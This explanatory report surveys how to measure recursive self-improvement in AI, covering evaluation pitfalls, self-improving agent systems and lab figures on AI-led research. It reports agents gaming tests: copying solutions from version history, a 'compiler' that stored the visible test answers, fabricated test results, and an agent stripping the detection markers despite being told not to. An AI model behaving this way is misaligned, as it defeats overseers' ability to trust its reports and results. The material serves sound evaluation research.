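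Requiring two successes eliminated the false gains in that comparison. But when Xu and colleagues compared each of their 11 evaluations of the untrained model with every other, the rule still produced false gains 5.8% of the time. They therefore combined all 11 into a baseline of 1,408 answers per problem and used a statistical test to check whether the trained model solved each problem more often. The test found no gains when they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as the "trained" one.

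They then compared several kinds of training on problems from the same source. The main difference was where the feedback came from. The table shows how many of 60 AIME problems each trained model clearly got better at:

| Source of feedback | Change in accuracy (points) | Gains on 22 problems the original solved rarely or never | Gains on the other 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
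| Majority vote, with reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 | 11 |
| Answer key, as in STaR | +1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| A stronger model's solutions, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 | 26, 26, 25 |
| No training | | 0 | 0 |

The gains from a stronger model appeared both on problems that the original model could solve some of the time and on problems it never solved. The gains from self-training were almost all in the first group, which supports the view that self-training mostly makes a model more reliable. The second group had only 10 problems, though, and the stronger model's advantage on them could be due to chance. The experiments also covered only three rounds with one model, so longer self-training might do better.

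Some of the losses were real too. On a set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but made the model unreliable at 106 problems it had usually solved. The untrained model typically appeared to lose about 8 such problems by chance.

The reinforcement learning runs on the AIME ladder eventually collapsed into endless repetition. In one run, majority-vote accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the collapse, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

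Xu and colleagues recommend seven practices:

- Measure how large each statistic is for an untrained model, and report the uncertainty.
- Give the untrained model as many checkpoints as the trained one.
- Judge each problem by many attempts.
- Compare each problem with a combined baseline, without relying on a fixed threshold.
- Record answer lengths. A model that learns to write longer answers may run out of space and seem to have forgotten how to solve problems.
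- Work out in advance how large a test needs to be. One safety test with 10 prompts showed a 10-point drop in refusals that disappeared with 50 prompts.
- Repeat the training at least three times and score every run on the same problems.

Five of these require only a new analysis of existing records. However, the two-success rule's false-gain rate took about nine evaluations of the untrained model to stabilize, more than a small study would have.

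### Test questions in the training data

If a tenth of the test questions leak into the training data and the model memorises the answers, a score of 50% rises to 55%. A leak before the loop began may inflate the scores from both before and after the loop, but a leak during the loop inflates only the later scores, so it looks like progress. This risk is greater when an agent collects its own data, and several agents in PostTrainBench trained on test questions.

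Xu and colleagues checked for overlap by comparing the problems' identification numbers and hashes of their text. A hash is a short code that is the same whenever the standardised text is the same. Comparing hashes is quick even for very large datasets, but it misses reworded questions because their hashes differ. Searching for similar wording or meaning can find reworded copies, but it also flags problems that are similar without being copies. Another option is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. Half of the AIME problems came from 2026, while the model's data ended in March 2025.

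A system can also adapt to a test without training on its questions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that automatically revise an agent's scaffold. Earlier work had used the same tasks to guide the revisions and to report the final score. Wang and colleagues instead used 45 command-line tasks for the revisions, 10 to choose the best version and 34 to test it. On those 34 tasks, the average score of three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

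### Judges with favourites

Many loops use a language model as the judge, and it may prefer answers that resemble its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Judges Matters* by having models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers from all four. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge saw its own answers.

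Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by comparing different judges' ratings of the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. All four judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Comparing one judge's ratings of different families is simpler, but it mixes favouritism with answer quality. That method puts Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at zero, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

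The preference remained when the researchers adjusted for answer length and for human opinions of quality. It shrank by 61% when they adjusted for how predictable the judge found the text, so familiarity may explain much of it. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. The judges were fairly old open models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Self-preference is also easy to overstate. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) checks whether the judge votes for a similar model's wrong answers just as often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the judge's writing style and post-training data also affect the bias.

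A judge's preference can create a false gain when training moves a model's answers towards what the judge likes. Otherwise, a constant preference does not necessarily create one, because it can affect scores equally before and after training. A preference for longer answers is a common example, and people in RSI Arena also tended to have it. Using judges from several model families reduces the risk, as does showing each pair of answers in both orders, though this doubles the number of judgements. People can provide a more independent check, but they cost much more. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), scoring answers with language models cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

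### Does reward hacking grow with capability?

Reward hacking becomes more likely as a search gets larger. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible programs gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A search that tries 10 programs has about a 1% chance of finding such a program, while one that tries 5,000 has about a 99% chance. The search then selects that program, because no legitimate solution can score higher. A more capable agent may be able to work out where the flaw is instead of finding it by chance.

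Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for this in records of coding agents that had passed their tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, the most common exploit was to find the official solution in the project's version history. The table shows how often the researchers confirmed cheating on tasks that the models passed:

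| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Cheating rose steeply with capability and then fell just as steeply in the newest models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4, so the fall was not only due to Fable 5.1 passing fewer of the tasks that were easy to exploit. But the models had different access to the internet and version histories, so the newest ones may have had fewer opportunities to cheat. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

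*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents did on tests they could see and on hidden tests. The agents built 30 programs, from a simple file reader to an operating system. The visible tests checked individual features, and the hidden ones checked those features in combination. All the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models generally lost fewer points on the hidden tests, though even the best lost some. Most of this gap could come from honest mistakes, because a programmer can write parts that work separately but not together. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply stored the answers to the visible tests.

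The gap between visible and hidden scores was also larger for longer programs, and extra search did not reliably close it. The two studies suggest that more capable models write better code but can also be better at finding exploits. Whether they use those exploits probably depends on their training and on what they can access in the test environment.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The simplest way to make cheating harder is to run the final test on a separate computer, where the agent cannot read the questions or change the scoring. The agent submits its model or program and gets back only a score, so an honest agent also learns less about its mistakes. An agent that can submit many times can still learn about the test from its scores, so the developer has to limit submissions or keep writing new questions.

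Blocking a known exploit can leave another one open. In one case that Luo and colleagues studied, a repair removed the hidden solution from the version history but left a copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The old exploit no longer worked, but an agent found the copy in one of seven new attempts. Luo and colleagues recommend letting agents try each repaired task from scratch, which also shows whether it can still be solved honestly. In another task, three models had downloaded the answer from the internet. After the researchers cut off access, each model tried three more times, and only one of the nine attempts succeeded.

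### Equal budgets

A system that makes five rounds of changes has also had five chances to solve each task, so the fair comparison is with the original system given five attempts. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison with three models on all 89 command-line tasks. When the methods could use each task's tests to pick out a successful attempt, the original scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks in five tries, and the revised scaffolds solved 79.0%. Most of the revisions' apparent benefit had come from the extra attempts.

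Without the tests, the models had to judge their own work. Choosing the best of five attempts raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, but revising the scaffold lowered it to 67.4%.

An equal-budget control can also confirm a gain. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise the scaffold as it played, with the same limit on actions. Wang and colleagues think revision helps more here because the games are unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. But each game had its own revisions, so the result doesn't show that revisions made for one game would help in another. Such a control can roughly double the cost of an experiment.

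### Can the evaluator improve too?

A fixed test eventually becomes too easy for an agent that keeps improving. Yang and colleagues argue that self-improving systems therefore need automatic evaluation, because people cannot write and grade tests fast enough. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe systems with "evolving feedback", which update their own methods and criteria for judging results. Existing tests often need repair too. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* reports an automated audit of 74 tasks, chosen because agents often failed them, which found problems with the benchmark in every one.

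Luo and colleagues give evidence that software can do some of this maintenance. Their automatic judges agreed with human reviewers in all 31 cases where the two reviewers agreed, but the reviewers disagreed on eight others, which were probably harder. The judges they name, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, come from the same companies as the models in the table, so a preference for models from their own family could affect their verdicts.

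The case against automatic improvement is that an evaluator can drift along with the system it evaluates. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, a model learned to judge its own judgements, and within one round it almost always preferred the judgement that gave the higher score. Liu and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can steer the process away from its goal. An evaluator that learns from the same feedback may be unable to detect the change.

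A reasonable compromise is to let software propose new questions and repairs but not decide whether to adopt them. Each proposal could be tested on cases that people have labelled and that neither the agent nor the evaluator can change. People would have to keep adding cases as the system takes on new kinds of work, so this saves only part of their labour. They would also need to rescore earlier versions of the system with each new evaluator. Otherwise, if the new evaluator gives scores five points higher for the same work, a system that has become two points worse will appear to have gained three.

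## Whether an improved system becomes better at improving

A careful evaluation can show that a system has become better at its tasks, but recursive self-improvement also depends on whether it has become better at making improvements. A few experiments have tested this skill directly, in systems that rewrite their own scaffolds and in models that learn to improve other models.

### Comparing the old improver with the new one

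An improver is whatever proposes the changes, such as a model or the scaffold around it. A fair test gives the old improver and the new one the same starting system, the same budget and tasks that neither has worked on, and then compares the gains. For an improver $I$, a starting system $S_0$ and a budget $B$, the gain is

$$G(I) = J\big(I(S_0, B)\big) - J(S_0)$$

Here $I(S_0, B)$ is the system the improver produces, and $J$ is the score on the unseen tasks. The new improver $I_1$ is better than the old one $I_0$ if $G(I_1) > G(I_0)$ by more than chance would explain. The improvement is recursive only if $I_0$ itself produced $I_1$. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by switching to a better model from another company.

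A rising score can't replace this test. Suppose two systems each go through four rounds:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with steady gains | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Score with growing gains | 40 | 42 | 46 | 52 | 60 |

Suppose two systems each gain 20 points over four rounds of self-improvement. The first gains 5 points every round, as it might if its improver never changed. The second gains 2, 4, 6 and then 8 points, as it might if each round also made the improver better.

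But gains can also grow because the budget grows. They can stay steady or shrink even when the system has become a better improver, because the easy improvements usually come first. Measured gains can also stop because the test can't detect further improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes agents that edit their own code and then slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. Restarting both improvers from the same system avoids these problems.

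Comparing a system with the successor it made can show that the successor is better at making improvements. To show that this ability keeps growing, researchers would need at least a third system, made by the second.

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, built a similar idea into the self-improvement loop. According to Ren and colleagues, it undid a system's changes to itself to keep its reward accelerating over the long term.

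### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. It started with a single agent and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, an agent from the archive read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search had used the 50 tasks to choose the best agent, so some of the gain on them was probably luck.

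The agents gave themselves better tools, such as one that replaces a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, so part of the gain may come from using more computation per task. The changes also helped with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the final one 59.5%.

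These results show that the agents became better at programming. To test whether they had also become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. In another version, they removed the archive, so that each new agent replaced the last. This version made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad change hampered all the later ones. The archive also kept agents that scored worse than their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best agent, and a loop that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

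The version with the original agent comes close to the test, since it had the same starting point and number of rounds as the full system. But the full system used many improvers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one. The comparison also measured progress on the same tasks that guided the search.

A separate experiment shows how such a system can game its feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote convincing accounts of tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers around records of real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They then ran the loop for 150 rounds to reduce these false accounts. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. It could still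 invent test results, but the checker could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't.

### Hyperagents: an improvement procedure that can change

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of poetry to explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine may not work outside programming. An agent that gets better at programming may well get better at rewriting its own program, but getting better at poetry probably wouldn't help it do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed, human-written procedure for turning an agent's failures into an instruction for the next change. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code.

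The researchers ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two kinds of task: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The meta agents wrote tools for tracking performance and a memory for lessons, which gave the system feedback on its learning. One memory entry recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at predicting decisions but rejected too many papers, and that version 64 was better balanced, along with a suggestion to combine the two.

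To test whether the meta agents had become better improvers, the researchers moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not change itself during the test. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs:

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
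|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 | 54 to 63 |

Given the same starting grader and number of attempts, the new meta agent gained 62 points and the original gained nothing. The system's own changes produced the new meta agent, and so this result meets the test.

However, the starting grader was unusually easy to improve, because it scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. The paper-review agent had begun with the same fault, so the new meta agent may already have contained a solution. Fixing formats is a narrower skill than improving a working grader.

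The advantage also shrank in a longer comparison in which both systems could keep editing their meta agents. After 200 rounds, the system that started with the earlier improvements reached 64% accuracy and the one that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements may have given the system a head start without raising the accuracy it could eventually reach.

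Improving a grader that is already good is a harder test. The researchers gave a new meta agent a grader that people had built, and after 200 rounds the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. They did not report a result for the original meta agent from the same start, so this gain doesn't show which meta agent is better at improving graders. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

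### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Weco, an AI company, makes an agent called AIDE that repeatedly edits code to raise a measurable score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one such agent rewrites another. The rewritten agent works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold building, with a fixed dollar budget for each. It can see one set of scores while it works, and a second, private set determines whether the system keeps the rewrite.

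In eight days without human intervention, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also gives the model short summaries instead of the full history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks.

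Not every accepted change was useful. The final version includes a rule against choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but Srikanth and colleagues found that the rule never changed which solution the agent picked. Another change repaired a scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases if any one of them failed. They point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it, but the repair could still have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher. It also shows that the agent could affect part of its own evaluation.

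The results on four outside benchmarks avoid this problem, because none of these benchmarks influenced the search. The final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. But the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not improve results on every benchmark.

The final version and the engineers' agent also produced fewer false speed-ups than the original agent. Srikanth and colleagues asked all three to write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics processors, then used those programs in real training runs to check whether the speed-ups persisted. The original agent's speed-ups counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final version and 39% for the engineers' agent. The search had never rewarded honesty on such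 tasks. The final version and the engineers' agent differed by only about three cases, too few to show that the final version was more honest.

None of these results shows that the system became better at improving. The engineers' agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so the improver stayed the same for all eight days. The main run was therefore self-improvement at most, even though Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive.

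Srikanth and colleagues tested the improver separately in what they call the ignition test. The engineers' agent and the version from step 47 each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting agent. The engineers' agent reached an average grade of 0.782 and the step-47 agent 0.780. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, which would be a valuable saving if further runs confirmed it. With so few runs, the researchers call the result inconclusive, and they say a decisive test would cost too much. The grades also came from the tasks used in the original search, so even a clear win would not have shown whether the skill carried over to new tasks.

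### RSI-Dojo: learning from other agents' training runs

Researchers can train a model to improve other models rather than wait for that ability to emerge. The main difficulty is finding enough practice tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes a system that turns research papers and existing tests into post-training tasks. It finds each dataset, rebuilds the scoring software and checks that everything runs. It also drops tasks on which a strong model doesn't outscore a weak one by at least ten points. The remaining 281 tasks cover fields such as medicine and finance.

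Frontier models then attempted these tasks, but even they repeatedly made the same mistakes, such as training on too little data or producing models that could not stop writing. The researchers removed attempts that showed bad habits or cheating, as well as those in which the trained model did not improve. They then fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324 attempts.

Both Qwen models became better training agents on PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to improve a small base model:

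| | 9 billion weights, before | 9 billion weights, after | 35 billion weights, before | 35 billion weights, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench score | 7.7% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 30.0% |
| Tasks with a completed training run, of 28 | 10 | 24 | 15 | 28 |
| Tasks with a better final model, of 28 | 1 | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Share of training rounds that helped | 15% | 12% | 25% | 35% |

The larger model slightly outscored GPT-5.5, which reached 27.8% in the same set-up. The larger model's choices also seem to have improved, since more of its training rounds helped. The smaller model gained mainly by completing training on many more tasks, but the share of its rounds that helped did not rise.

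On a shorter version of the benchmark, the larger model scored 53.3 after training on attempts that passed both filters, compared with 30.7 using only the filter for bad habits and 26.1 using only the filter for results. Each filter removed some attempts that the other would have kept, because an attempt can succeed despite bad habits and a careful attempt can still fail.

The filter for results also kept most attempts at difficult mathematics out of the training data, because they rarely produced a measurable gain. On the shorter benchmark, the larger model made no progress in competition mathematics. A training agent that learns only from success may therefore learn little about the tasks where improvement is hardest.

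The skill worked on all four of the benchmark's base models, and the larger agent's score rose by 16 to 18 points on each. The trained and untrained agents started from the same base models, so this is a fair comparison of the two as improvers. But the trained agent learned from stronger models, not from the untrained agent's work, and the researchers never used it to train its own successor, which they describe as future work.

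### Replacing training runs with predictions

RSI-Dojo's agents learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning could let a model discover better ideas than its teachers had, but it needs a score for every idea the model proposes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training one fairly small language model to score a proposal takes about 45 hours on a high-end processor. Scoring 25,600 proposals this way would take more than a million processor-hours and cost over $16 million.

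Their method, LM2LM, predicts most of the results. It trains Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to a language model's architecture or training. The true value of a proposal is the amount by which it lowers the model's prediction error, and the method estimates this as follows:

1. The researchers carry out 100 real training runs and record what each change did.
2. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, reads these records and predicts the gain from each new proposal.
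3. Reinforcement learning uses the predictions, with adjustments that favour variety and penalise repeated or unusable ideas, to train the proposing model.
4. At three points during training, the researchers carry out the proposals with the highest predicted gains and add the real results to the records.

The fourth step is necessary because training favours whatever the predictor overrates. In one case, the predictor predicted that a change to the training algorithm of NanoChat, a small model, would help, but it did harm. When the records stayed fixed, that change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for NanoChat. With the real result in the records, its share fell to 8%.

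Lin and colleagues also checked how often the predictor correctly picked the better of two proposals. With fixed records, its accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end, below the 50% expected by chance. With the updates, it stayed between 61% and 69%. Testing the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1 on new tasks, compared with 10.8 for testing the same number chosen at random.

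The researchers then carried out real training runs on tasks that the proposing model had not practised. They also repeated the whole process without any data from the Qwen3 family of models, then tested the result on that family. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, a measure of prediction error:

| Proposing model | Average gain, new tasks | Harmful proposals, new tasks | Average gain, unseen model family |
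|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with records in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol with records in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% | 53.7 |

The trained model made better proposals on average than GPT-6 Sol, which had supplied its feedback. The generation-verification gap may explain this, since the predictor also had real results to help it judge. The method used 200 real training runs in all, while the models with records in their prompts had results from 300.

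On the unseen family, the trained model beat GPT-6 Sol in only 62.5% of cases, so a few large gains probably account for much of its average lead. The results also cover only single proposals, not whole research projects. The models it improved were much smaller than itself, so it is unclear whether its ideas would work at its own size.

### What the experiments establish about recursion

The five systems give quite different evidence:

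| System | Did the new improver do better? | Where the new improver came from | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Probably, at programming | The system's own changes | Model, tests, rules for the archive |
| Hyperagents | Yes, on an unseen task | The system's own changes | Model, tasks, tests, choice of which version to modify |
| AIDE² | No clear difference | Rewrites by the engineers' agent | Models, tasks, budgets, rule for accepting changes |
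| RSI-Dojo | Yes, on PostTrainBench | Stronger models' examples | Filters, training method, tests |
| LM2LM | Yes, on new tasks and a new model family | A stronger model's predictions and real runs | Predictor, reward formula, training method, tests |

Of the five experiments, Hyperagents is the only one that clearly meets both conditions, since its new improver did better on an unseen task and came from the system's own work. But it directly compares only the original meta agent with a later one. The later agent resulted from many edits, and the researchers did not measure whether each edit made the next one more productive. None of the experiments compared three successive improvers this way, so none shows whether the gains were steady or growing.

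In their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu and colleagues similarly find that systems can sometimes improve how they produce later changes, but that no study has yet shown reliable acceleration.

Of the two systems with the most convincing gains on new tasks, Hyperagents rewrote only the scaffold around the model, and LM2LM trained only the model's weights. An experiment could combine the two approaches by having the trained model propose changes to its own successor, training that successor, and then giving both the same unfamiliar models to improve. It would need real training runs at the model's own size, where predicted feedback would save the most money but a wrong prediction would also cost the most.

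## How much of their successors' development AI models now do

Most of these experiments used small models and fixed budgets. At the largest AI companies, people already work with thousands of agents on the next frontier model, and the companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the work the agents do. But the companies choose what to measure, and they often use one model to judge another's work.

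### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

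Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that sharply reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but without Claude the company might have tolerated the errors. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

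Anthropic gets a more controlled measure from a test it repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by a factor of about 3 on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training.

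Every version of Claude gets the same starting code, so this is close to a fair comparison of an older improver with a newer one. The newer one did far better, but people did much of the work on it, so the result doesn't show recursive self-improvement. The task also has unusually good feedback, because timing the code and running a set of checks shows whether a change helped.

Anthropic's agents had more freedom in a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also worked about ten times as long, since two people working normal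 hours would have worked about 80 hours in total. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

### Choosing the next step

Deciding what to try next, which researchers do constantly, is the kind of agency that has been hardest for models. Anthropic tested it with records of real sessions in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's decision was better.

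The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, at 51% of the 129 moments, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, at 64%, or about 17 more moments. A researcher had made a poor choice at every one of these moments, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

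A rough calculation combines the two results. If a fraction $q$ of all decisions are like the poor ones and the rest are like the strong ones, the model's suggestion wins with probability

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

This exceeds one half only if $q$ is above about 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions before the model's choices were better overall. (Many real decisions are neither poor nor strong, so the true threshold could be different.)

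The improvement between models is better evidence than either score alone, because a constant preference for Claude's style would have raised both.

### What it means for Claude to lead the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its model research and development Claude does. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. At a lower level, called collaboration, it does large chunks of the work under close direction.

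For example, an engineer might ask why a training run has slowed down, and Claude might plan the tests, run them and report the cause. Claude would be leading that task. If the engineer decided on each test and Claude only ran it, they would be collaborating.

The levels come from Ho, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal by the research group Epoch AI for tracking the automation of AI research. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the most detail on how Anthropic applied them:

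1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude model assigned each one a level of automation.

By this method, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. In August, more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

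Claude therefore did much of the rating, and a separate copy of Claude is not an independent judge. The bias could go either way, because records that leave out a person's corrections would make Claude seem more autonomous than it was, while records that leave out casual use of Claude would make it seem less so. Anthropic could check for bias by asking the people who did a random sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings.

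The jump from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the underlying change. If Claude's share of a task grows a little each month, the figure doesn't change until Claude goes from collaborating on the task to leading it, and many tasks may have reached that point at about the same time.

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took people no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures themselves.

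### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

According to figures released with the announcement, the median OpenAI researcher who uses coding agents now consumes more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of these users consume more than $7,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The research organisation records 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. As recently as June, agents worked fewer hours than people did.

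Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as agents doing three days' work for every day a researcher works. However, the figure seems to be based on how long the agents run rather than how much they accomplish. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach would count as much as one that solves the problem in the same time, and an agent can do in an hour what would take a person a week.

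龙 reports in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that agent activity grew in all six categories of research between January and August. The largest increase was in writing research and infrastructure code, followed by technical help and review, then launching, monitoring and debugging runs. Decisions about what to do, and whether to continue or stop, still made up a very small share of the agents' output. That share might be small even if agents made all the decisions, because a decision to stop takes far fewer words than a training program.

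Each active experimenter also ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company doesn't attribute the increase entirely to agents, because its researchers also had much more computing power.

OpenAI also published test scores when it released GPT-5.6, reporting a self-improvement score of 57.9%, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Such a score can show that a model is more capable, but it doesn't measure how much of the company's research the model does. Comparing companies is even harder because they don't agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that some count any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others require full autonomy.

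### AlphaEvolve and a 1% saving

Google DeepMind reports that its system AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, cut Gemini's total training time by 1% by speeding up one of the programs used in training. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them, then builds on the best versions. The program it improved was a kernel, a small program that runs constantly on AI processors, which Google used to multiply large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23% faster.

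The two figures differ so much because the kernel is only one part of training. If a part that takes a fraction $f$ of the total time becomes 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19f$$

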